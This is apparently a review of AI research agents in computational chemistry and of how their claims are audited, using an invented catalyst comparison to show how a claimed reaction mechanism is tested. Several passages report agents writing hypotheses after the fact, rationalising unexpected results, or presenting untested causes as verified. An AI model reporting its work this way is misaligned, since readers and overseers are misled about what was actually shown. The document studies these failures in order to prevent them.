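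The code reproduced the reported results in 33 repositories, but in eight of them it did not match the written account, for instance because it used a different method from the one described. Rerunning the experiments would not have revealed the mismatch in any of the eight. ReAgent detected seven of them by comparing the text with the code. It reached the correct verdict on both the code and the results for 68 of the 96 repositories, compared with 34 for OpenAI's Codex using the same underlying model. Shen and colleagues note that a repository can pass both checks and still support a wrong scientific conclusion.

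*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking causes. Its research agent, XCIENTIST, keeps records that link each idea to its source, the code that implements it and the experiments that test it. The researchers audited these links for faults, including conclusions that credit an improvement to a single component when the experiment tested only the whole system.

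The table combines their counts for conclusions drawn from experiments, across three tasks in machine learning and scientific computing.

| System | Conclusions checked | Confirmed mismatch | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of problem into one rate, which for XCIENTIST ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the tasks and types of link. XCIENTIST's rate was lower than those of the other three systems in every comparison, but most of its advantage came from better records, and EvoScientist had no confirmed mismatches among these conclusions. The audit labels are also open to dispute, since people who reviewed 20 of them with access to more evidence kept 14.

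The records did make it easier to see what the agent had not shown. In one study, XCIENTIST improved a memory system's score from 0.306 to 0.391, but the study lacked tests with some of the components removed, so the researchers did not say which changes were responsible. In a traffic-forecasting study, removing a filter barely changed the error, and the agent replaced the filter with something else. Removing a component directly tests whether it matters, but chemists rarely have such a convenient test.

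### Where the record stops

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three things that these checks connect. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a script or a simulation model (DREAMS uses "artefact" for a stored result instead). The verdict is the tool's output, such as "converged". A well-validated tool makes the verdict a reliable statement about the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact addresses the claim.

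Suppose the invented report claims that B's barrier is 1.4 kcal/mol lower because trifluoromethyl withdraws electrons. DFT calculations gave barriers of 18.2 kcal/mol for A and 16.8 kcal/mol for B. Provenance checks can establish that these numbers came from those calculations and that the settings were properly tested. But the calculations address only the difference in barriers, not its cause, since the steric explanation fits the same numbers.

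Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, then translating each artefact back into a plain sentence and comparing it with the claim. For the catalysts, the sentence might be "this computes the barriers for two complexes that differ in one group". That leaves out electron withdrawal, so an auditor should record the reason as unchecked and let a person decide what to do about it. The researchers have worked through the procedure only on a small mathematical example with two claims. It wouldn't show whether the reason is true, but it would at least keep a report from presenting the reason as checked just because the number was.

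They also warn against treating agreement between AI systems as evidence that an artefact matches its claim, because two models can misread a claim in the same way. Several of the checks above use majority votes among runs of a model, which reduce random errors but not errors that the runs share.

DREAMS does not check reasons this way. Its report tool accepts findings and a conclusion as ordinary prose and checks only the numbers in them, so a reason without a number would pass, as it could in OmniScientist. DREAMS also has a tool that suggests which calculation settings might be responsible for a surprising result, but it does not look for chemical causes. The agent's instructions call these suggestions hypotheses and tell it to change one setting at a time. Testing settings this way would have helped in the February study of platinum complexes, where El Agente Quntur blamed its choice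 of functional without testing it.

Other systems do record reasons. *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* describes a 2026 project in which agents connect the numerical results to physical mechanisms in the final stage. A ledger links each claim to its evidence, other agents review the links, and people approve the interpretations. This makes a reason easier to examine, but linking a mechanism to the result it was written to explain does not test the mechanism. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that logs record what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. Even tracing claims to evidence is hard in long runs, where agents summarise and reuse one another's results, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists it as an open problem.

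In the CO study, a well-sourced number appears beside a doubtful reason. DREAMS's record supports its calculated result that CO is more stable in the hollow, but experiments find CO on top of single platinum atoms. This disagreement is a well-known weakness of standard DFT, and the developers acknowledge that functionals of this type are unlikely to match experiment fully.

After the agent finished, the developers themselves calculated how much charge moves from the platinum to the CO. CO gains 0.15 to 0.18 electrons more in the hollow than on top of an atom. They write that this stronger sharing of electrons explains why CO favours the hollow, but at best it explains this preference in DFT. Chemists often attribute DFT's mistaken preference for the hollow to functionals that make this transfer too easy.

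The explanation also fits the developers' own figures only loosely. The LDA functional favours the hollow by 0.318 eV, about three times as much as the PBE functional does. If the extra charge alone explained this preference, it should be larger with LDA, but it is 0.16 electrons with LDA and 0.18 with PBE. The two functionals differ in other ways, so this mismatch doesn't refute the explanation. All of these numbers could pass a provenance check despite the mismatch.

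## Testing the claimed mechanism before it is reported

To test a reason such as "because trifluoromethyl withdraws electrons", someone first has to express the cause as a quantity they can calculate, and work out what that quantity should be if a rival cause is right. Chemists have a well-established way to do this for reaction barriers.

### Turning a cause into an energy

Two molecules that react must both bend or stretch out of their preferred shapes, which costs energy. They also attract and repel each other as they meet. Bickelhaupt and Houk (2017), in *Analyzing Reaction Rates with the Distortion/Interaction-Activation Strain Model*, review a method that separates these two contributions. Their groups developed it independently, so it has two names, but the equation is the same:

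barrier = distortion energy + interaction energy

For a catalyst, an agent would start from the transition state, delete the reacting molecule and compute the energy of the catalyst alone, frozen in its bent shape. It would then do the same for the reacting molecule, with the catalyst deleted. The distortion energy is the sum of these two energies minus the energies of the relaxed molecules. The interaction energy is the barrier minus the distortion energy, and it is usually negative because the two molecules attract each other overall.

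Energy decomposition analysis splits the interaction energy further, into three terms:

- Pauli repulsion is the cost of pushing filled orbitals into the same space. In these calculations it is the usual meaning of "steric repulsion".
- The electrostatic term covers the attraction and repulsion between the charges of the two molecules.
- The orbital term is the energy gained when electrons spread from filled orbitals into empty ones.

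Analyses like this can show that a convincing explanation is wrong. *The Huisgen Reaction*, a review of a family of ring-forming reactions, gives an example from calculations by Ess and Houk. A common rule is that two molecules react quickly when the filled orbitals of one are close in energy to the empty orbitals of the other. By that rule, ethylene should react much faster than acetylene, because its highest filled orbital is 1 eV higher and its lowest empty orbital is 1 eV lower. But the barriers they computed for reactions with one partner were almost identical, at 85 and 84 kJ/mol (20.3 and 20.1 kcal/mol).

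Across nine reaction partners, the barriers correlated with the distortion energies, with an r² of 0.973. Some correlation is expected because the distortion energy is part of the barrier. Even so, an agent that had only the orbital energies could have written a fluent explanation for a difference in reaction speed that doesn't exist.

### The two catalysts, term by term

Suppose the agent runs both analyses on the invented catalysts, A with its tert-butyl group and B with its trifluoromethyl group. All values are in kcal/mol.

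| Term | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 25.0 | 24.8 | −0.2 |
| Pauli repulsion | 30.0 | 30.1 | +0.1 |
| Electrostatic | −18.0 | −18.1 | −0.1 |
| Orbital | −18.8 | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| Barrier | 18.2 | 16.8 | −1.4 |

The last three terms before the total sum to the interaction energy, which is −6.8 kcal/mol for A and −8.0 for B. B's stronger interaction therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 kcal/mol gap, all of it in the orbital term.

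If tert-butyl crowds the transition state, A should need more distortion, have more Pauli repulsion, or both. These two terms sum to 55.0 for A and 54.9 for B, so at most a small part of the gap looks steric. The electronic explanation fits better, because an electron-poor metal should be stabilized more when the reacting molecule donates electrons to it. A chemist who started at even odds and considered this pattern five times more likely under the electronic explanation would end at 5 to 1 in its favor.

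Crowding could still affect the orbital term indirectly by holding the reacting molecule further from the metal, so that their orbitals overlap less. That greater distance should also reduce Pauli repulsion. Pauli repulsion is almost the same for A and B, but extra repulsion from the bulky group could cancel the reduction.

To test a claimed cause, the agent has to look at more than the transition state. Bickelhaupt and Houk warn that an analysis at that single point can give the wrong cause. In their SN2 example, a better attacking group lowers the barrier because it interacts more strongly with the other molecule throughout the reaction. This also moves the transition state to an earlier point, where the breaking bond has stretched less and the other molecule is less distorted. Lower distortion can then look like the cause, even though the distortion is identical when reactions with the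 better and worse attacking groups are compared at the same length of the breaking bond. *Factors Controlling the Diels–Alder Reactivity of Hetero‐1,3‐Butadienes* similarly warns against comparing reactions only at their own transition states.

The agent should repeat the decomposition at several points along both reaction paths and compare A with B at equal bond lengths. If B's orbital term is stronger at each length, the electronic explanation is still supported. If the advantage disappears, the difference at the transition state probably came from the difference in bond length.

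The 1.4 kcal/mol gap is also within the typical error of a DFT barrier, and that error may not fully cancel between the two catalysts. The decomposition can't remove the error, because Bickelhaupt and Houk's model is exact only in the sense that its terms add up to the barrier the chosen method gives, including that method's errors.

The agent should repeat the barriers and the decomposition with a second method, preferably one not closely related to the first. If B's barrier is no longer lower, there is nothing to explain yet. If the gap remains but shifts to the distortion term, the agent can report the gap without claiming a cause.

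### The argument over ethane

Chemists can measure a barrier, but they have to define the terms in the table, which can't be measured. Different definitions can give different causes for the same barrier, even in a molecule as simple as ethane.

Ethane consists of two CH₃ groups joined by a single bond. As one group turns, the molecule alternates between a staggered shape, in which the C–H bonds on one carbon sit between those on the other, and an eclipsed shape, in which they line up. The eclipsed shape is about 3 kcal/mol higher in energy. Textbooks usually attribute this to steric repulsion between the aligned bonds.

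Pophristic and Goodman, in *Origin of Methyl Torsional Barriers*, proposed a more complicated explanation, in which much of the barrier comes from a weakening of the carbon–carbon bond. In 2001, they recalculated ethane's structure with different interactions removed. Removing the repulsion didn't change the preferred shape, but removing hyperconjugation, in which electrons from a C–H bond on one carbon spread into an empty orbital on the other, made ethane prefer the eclipsed shape. They concluded that hyperconjugation, not steric repulsion, keeps ethane staggered.

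In *The case for steric repulsion causing the staggered conformation of ethane* (2003), Bickelhaupt and Baerends argued that there was no reason to abandon the steric explanation and discussed why different analyses lead to different views.

*Dissecting the hindered rotation of ethane* explains that hyperconjugation and steric repulsion are both present in real ethane, so measuring one means switching the other off in a model. To switch off hyperconjugation, a chemist has to decide what the electrons would look like if each stayed on its own side of the molecule, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Under one definition of steric repulsion, the eclipsed shape has more repulsion if the bond lengths can adjust as the molecule turns, but the staggered shape has more if they can't.

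For A and B, this objection mainly affects the last step. The distortion energy is calculated from the energies of whole molecules in definite shapes, so the ethane dispute doesn't affect it. The finding that most of the gap comes from the interaction energy is therefore fairly safe. The claim that the gap comes from the orbital term rather than Pauli repulsion depends more on how those terms are defined.

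Comparing two similar catalysts also helps, because any arbitrariness in a definition should affect both similarly. Bickelhaupt helped develop the scheme in the table and defended the steric explanation of ethane, so the scheme is unlikely to be biased against steric effects. A second scheme with different definitions would still be a useful check. If the two schemes give different causes, the report should include that disagreement.

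Another reply is to test whether an explanation holds across a series of molecules. *The Gauche Effect in XCH2CH2X Revisited* (2021) does this for ethane with a halogen atom on each carbon. Hyperconjugation favours a shape in which the two halogens sit close together, while Pauli repulsion pushes them apart. Hyperconjugation is the stronger effect for small fluorine atoms, which stay close, but repulsion is stronger for larger halogens, which move to opposite sides. An explanation based only on hyperconjugation would therefore fail for the larger halogens, much as a wrong explanation can fail Eulig's regime-shift check.

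The safest test of A and B changes the molecule instead of dividing up its energy. If the agent moves both groups to the far end of the ligand, the remaining gap doesn't depend on how anyone defines an orbital term. Energy decomposition is more useful for choosing such a test and predicting its result.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

An agent can run a good test and then ignore it, or decide afterwards what the result means. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026), Takahara and Mizoguchi try to prevent this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which adds a register of hypotheses to an ordinary research agent.

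Each entry in the register contains a hypothesis, an observable prediction, and a belief, which is the probability the agent currently assigns to the hypothesis. When the agent has a result, it attaches the result to a hypothesis as evidence, says whether the result supports or refutes it, and states a new belief with a reason. The register keeps every earlier entry, so a reader can trace how each belief changed.

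The agent can change its belief in a hypothesis only by attaching evidence that passes a validation gate, a rule enforced in code. For a calculation, the agent has to certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. The code also lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its belief is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if its belief is at most 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason.

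Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about crystals. In each, the agent had to determine which structures a particular machine-learned potential (a fast model trained to approximate quantum-chemical energies) favours across a family of compounds, and why. For one question, they also ran a planning agent with the same language model, GPT-5.5, and the same calculation tools. Each agent did three runs.

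The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol usually updated its beliefs after getting a piece of evidence. But only the protocol includes a tool for recording beliefs, so the difference partly reflects what each agent could record. The comparison also doesn't show which agent's explanations were more accurate.

#### A plausible explanation that failed

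In one of the crystal studies, the agent had to explain how two kinds of metal atom arrange themselves in compounds called double perovskites. One hypothesis involved the Jahn–Teller effect, in which certain metal ions lower their energy by distorting the atoms around them. Chemists know the effect well, and this explanation would have looked natural in a discussion section. The agent's belief in the hypothesis started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after testing, which corresponds to evidence of about 6 to 1 against it. Its belief in a revised version, about how well the two metals complement each other in their bonding, fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

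Another hypothesis, that differences in size and bonding can order the metals even when their charges are equal, rose from 0.45 to 0.83. In all three studies, the agent also used its final rule to predict the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. This supports the rule better than a fit to the compounds it started with.

The results apply to the potential and may not hold for real crystals. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the evidence includes no electronic-structure calculations. The Jahn–Teller effect comes from the behaviour of electrons, so it may have been refuted here only because the potential had not learned it well.

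#### Hypotheses that started high

A more general weakness is that every hypothesis with a starting belief above 0.7 ended as supported, and none ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have assigned high beliefs only when they were justified, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

The thresholds make the second reading harder to dismiss. The table shows, as a likelihood ratio, how strong the evidence would have to be under Bayes' rule to move belief in a hypothesis from its starting level to a verdict.

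| Starting belief | To reach "supported" | To reach "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (average for a new idea) | 7.4 to 1 in favour | 2.2 to 1 against |
| 0.50 | 4 to 1 in favour | 4 to 1 against |
| 0.70 (average for a refined hypothesis) | 1.7 to 1 in favour | 9.3 to 1 against |
| 0.81 (average for a merged hypothesis) | already there | 17 to 1 against |

A hypothesis that starts with a belief of 0.70 needs only weak evidence to count as supported. A high starting belief can be reasonable, because the agent refines or merges hypotheses only after some of them have evidence. Still, requiring at least one strong test, whatever the starting belief, would better protect against accepting familiar explanations such as steric crowding on weak evidence, since a model is likely to rate them highly at the start.

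The agent also states its own beliefs and certifies its own evidence. The protocol doesn't calculate a belief from the data, so an agent could call a result strong support for its explanation even when a rival explanation predicts the same result. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding checks by code or an independent auditor.

### Competing mechanisms in ARCHE

*Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, September 2026) describes ARCHE, an agent that applies a similar idea to chemical reactions. ARCHE proposes several mechanisms for a reaction, plans calculations to choose between them, and revises its proposals when the results don't fit. GPT-5 proposes the mechanisms and plans the work, while a smaller model trained on computational chemistry checks the input files and results for the Gaussian simulation package.

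#### A reaction driven by blue light

The most relevant study concerns an unpublished reaction in which blue light removes an iodine atom from a boron-containing molecule. Laboratory experiments had shown that the reaction needs light, a phosphine and the base caesium carbonate. Adding TEMPO, which traps radicals, suppressed the reaction. Nobody had worked out how the light breaks the carbon–iodine bond.

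ARCHE considered six possible mechanisms. It ruled out the single-step mechanisms without radicals because their barriers were as high as 46.0 kcal/mol. At room temperature, a reaction with that barrier would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Next, ARCHE checked what could absorb the light. Blue light at 450 nanometres delivers 63.6 kcal/mol, but the iodine compound needed 102.8 kcal/mol on its own and 75.8 kcal/mol when paired with the deprotonated phosphine. ARCHE then proposed that caesium also joins the complex, which lowered the calculated excitation energy to 64.0 kcal/mol, close to the energy of the light.

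This was a real test, because the new complex could have needed far too much energy, as the earlier candidates did. But calculated excitation energies are often wrong by several kcal/mol, so ARCHE would probably have accepted anything from the high 50s to about 70. With errors of that size, the rejection at 102.8 kcal/mol is still secure, but the one at 75.8 is somewhat less so. The TEMPO result fits any mechanism with radicals, so it doesn't favour the caesium complex over another radical route.

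Li and colleagues call the mechanism plausible, which seems right. A chemist could test it by measuring how much blue light the mixture absorbs with and without the iodine compound. If the proposed complex is the main absorber, the absorption should largely disappear without the iodine compound. If it remains, the phosphine and base may be absorbing the light on their own.

#### Recovering a known mechanism

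To check ARCHE's reliability, the team gave it a reaction that the Houk group had explained in 2016. The reaction makes two mirror-image products in unequal amounts, and the explanation depends on which transition states lead to each. ARCHE received the reactants, product, catalyst, solvent and temperature, but not the published mechanism or the product ratio.

It found 12 transition states within 24 hours and without human help, including all nine from the original study. The lowest-energy routes to the two products differed by 1.9 kcal/mol, compared with 1.6 from experiment. That is good agreement, although GPT-5 may have seen the 2016 paper in training. The team kept the answers out of its own model's training data but couldn't do the same for GPT-5.

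#### A cause inside a computed result

The third study examined why some ligands make a nickel catalyst attach a new group at a different position on a molecule. ARCHE compared three possible factors and chose the energy needed to twist a nickel–hydrogen bond out of the plane of the complex as the explanation. Ligands with a methyl group next to the nitrogen made this twist easier, and these same ligands change the position of attachment.

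The calculations support that pattern. The paper adds that the methyl group makes the twist easier "through steric repulsion", but this explanation is untested, since a twisting energy doesn't show whether repulsion is the cause. It is reasonable because the methyl group sits close to the metal. An energy decomposition could test it, as could a ligand with a group of similar size but a different electronic effect.

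### Whether imposed structure helps

These systems are designed on the assumption that the right structure can make an agent test its explanations. In the trace study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the scaffold made little difference, but neither scaffold they tried imposed this kind of structure. Two later experiments imposed more of it, with discouraging results.

Kuroki and colleagues gave nine models explicit instructions for choosing between catalytic mechanisms. The models had to update their beliefs, say how the remaining mechanisms differed, design an experiment to separate them, and predict what each mechanism would produce. Judge models rated the predictions higher with the instructions for all nine. But how often the experiments identified the right mechanism changed by between -5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero, though the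 study could have missed a modest effect.

Two traces from the benchmark show why a well-written plan may not be enough. Both agents had narrowed the possibilities to nearly the same few mechanisms. One proposed using very little starting material. One of the mechanisms needs a second molecule of that material to bind to the catalyst, so the reaction should stall if that mechanism is right and continue if one of the others is. The other agent set out to test whether the catalyst's activation was reversible, but it proposed adding product, which doesn't bear directly on that question. Both plans include a hypothesis and an experiment, but only the first plan's experiment tests its hypothesis well.

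In the other experiment, reported in *The Little Scientist*, independent researcher Smith (2026) built an agent that had to follow the scientific method while writing software to find patterns in DNA. Each round required a hypothesis, a numerical prediction, new code, a test and a comparison of the result with the prediction. Having registered the plan in advance, Smith then removed parts of this structure to see which ones mattered.

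| Version | Average best score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.803 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 separate attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Minimal prompt, with the last attempt supplied | 0.891 | not compared here |

The full method did worse than asking the same model 15 times and keeping the best program. On a separate set of data, the best programs from all three approaches scored almost the same. The result fell within the agent's predicted range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the version, and the predictions didn't improve during a run.

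Smith's study used one model, GLM-4.7, on one task, and the aim was to write a better program, not to explain anything. A test that rules out a false explanation may not improve a program's score. Smith also reports that when the prompt merely told the agent to follow the scientific method, it sometimes wrote the hypothesis afterwards or rationalised an unexpected result. Making the agent save a prediction to a file before writing code ensured that the prediction came first. This didn't raise the score, but it helps anyone who needs to know which explanations came first.

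An agent may also fail to respond to evidence it has. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on biological data and then withdrew or reversed the evidence. The agents often kept their original answers. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% when answers counted only if they depended on the evidence. They responded better to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding the data. A chemistry agent might interpret a test more fairly if the results called the groups X and Y instead of tert-butyl and trifluoromethyl.

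Structure seems more promising when it determines which experiment the agent runs, as in Kabra and colleagues' system, or when it makes the agent name rival mechanisms in advance, as in El Agente Quntur's study of methyl isocyanide.

Results with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol still depend on the model's ability. On one of the crystal questions, runs with GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses, and every one reached a verdict or was shelved. With GPT-4.1, the average was 4.0, and in one run the agent did calculations but never attached any of them as evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that a protocol can't replace the model's ability. But it can make the gaps visible, so a reader of that GPT-4.1 run would see three hypotheses with no evidence.

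There is little reason to expect that telling an agent to reason scientifically will make its explanations true. The case for having code control which explanations the agent may call "tested" is stronger, because that works even if the agent's reasoning doesn't improve.

### A procedure for reporting a mechanism

For the invented catalysts, such a procedure could have five steps:

1. State the claim as a contrast. "B's barrier is lower than A's because trifluoromethyl draws electrons from the metal" is specific enough to test. "Electronic effects are important" isn't.
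2. Name a rival that would explain the same numbers. Here it is crowding by tert-butyl.
3. Choose a test on which the two disagree, and record the method and thresholds before running it. The agent will move both groups to the far end of the ligand. If at least 0.9 of the 1.4 kcal/mol gap remains, the electronic explanation passes. If 0.4 or less remains, the steric explanation passes. Anything in between settles nothing.
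4. Run the test with two methods and keep the results, whatever they are. Both methods must give the same verdict.
5. Have code compare the results with the thresholds and decide which label the claim may carry.

The thresholds have to be set first because calculations are quick and inexpensive to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) rejects the objection that there is little point in registering plans when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, since a researcher can easily try different versions until one works, and readers won't see the others. Similarly, an agent could test a group at six positions on a ligand and report only the position that suits its explanation.

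The result may also fit neither explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an agent that only divides its belief among its existing hypotheses can hide the fact that they all predict the data badly. For instance, if the gap grew to 3 kcal/mol when the groups moved, neither explanation would have predicted it, and the agent should look for a third.

Suppose 1.1 kcal/mol of the gap remains with the first method and 1.2 with the second. The original report had this sentence:

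> B is faster by 1.4 kcal/mol because its trifluoromethyl group withdraws electron density from the metal.

The agent could replace it with this one:

> B's computed barrier is 1.4 kcal/mol lower than A's. When we moved both groups away from the reaction site, at least 1.1 kcal/mol of that gap remained. This supports electron withdrawal, rather than crowding, as the main cause.

The first part is a computed result, or a measured one if it came from a laboratory. The rest is a tested mechanism, and the report should cite the test, ideally with a reference to the stored calculation like those in DREAMS. If the agent hadn't run the test, the claim would be an untested explanation:

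> B's computed barrier is 1.4 kcal/mol lower than A's. Electron withdrawal by the trifluoromethyl group or crowding by the tert-butyl group could explain the difference, but we have not tested either.

If the claim fails, the agent should report that too, so that the next person doesn't propose the same explanation. If the result falls in the middle range, the agent should report the number and state that the test was inconclusive.

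The extra work is considerable but manageable. The original comparison needed two barriers. The test adds two more, and repeating all four with a second method brings the total to eight. The agent can save time by keeping the structures from the first method and recomputing only their energies with the second. A decomposition at 20 points along each of two paths would add 80 short calculations, since Bickelhaupt and Houk count two per point, plus the work of finding the paths.

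A chemist should also spend a few minutes checking that the rival explanation is serious and that the test can distinguish it from the claimed one, because code can't check either. For large molecules or reactions with many steps, the calculations may take more computing time than the explanation is worth. The agent can then report the explanation as untested.
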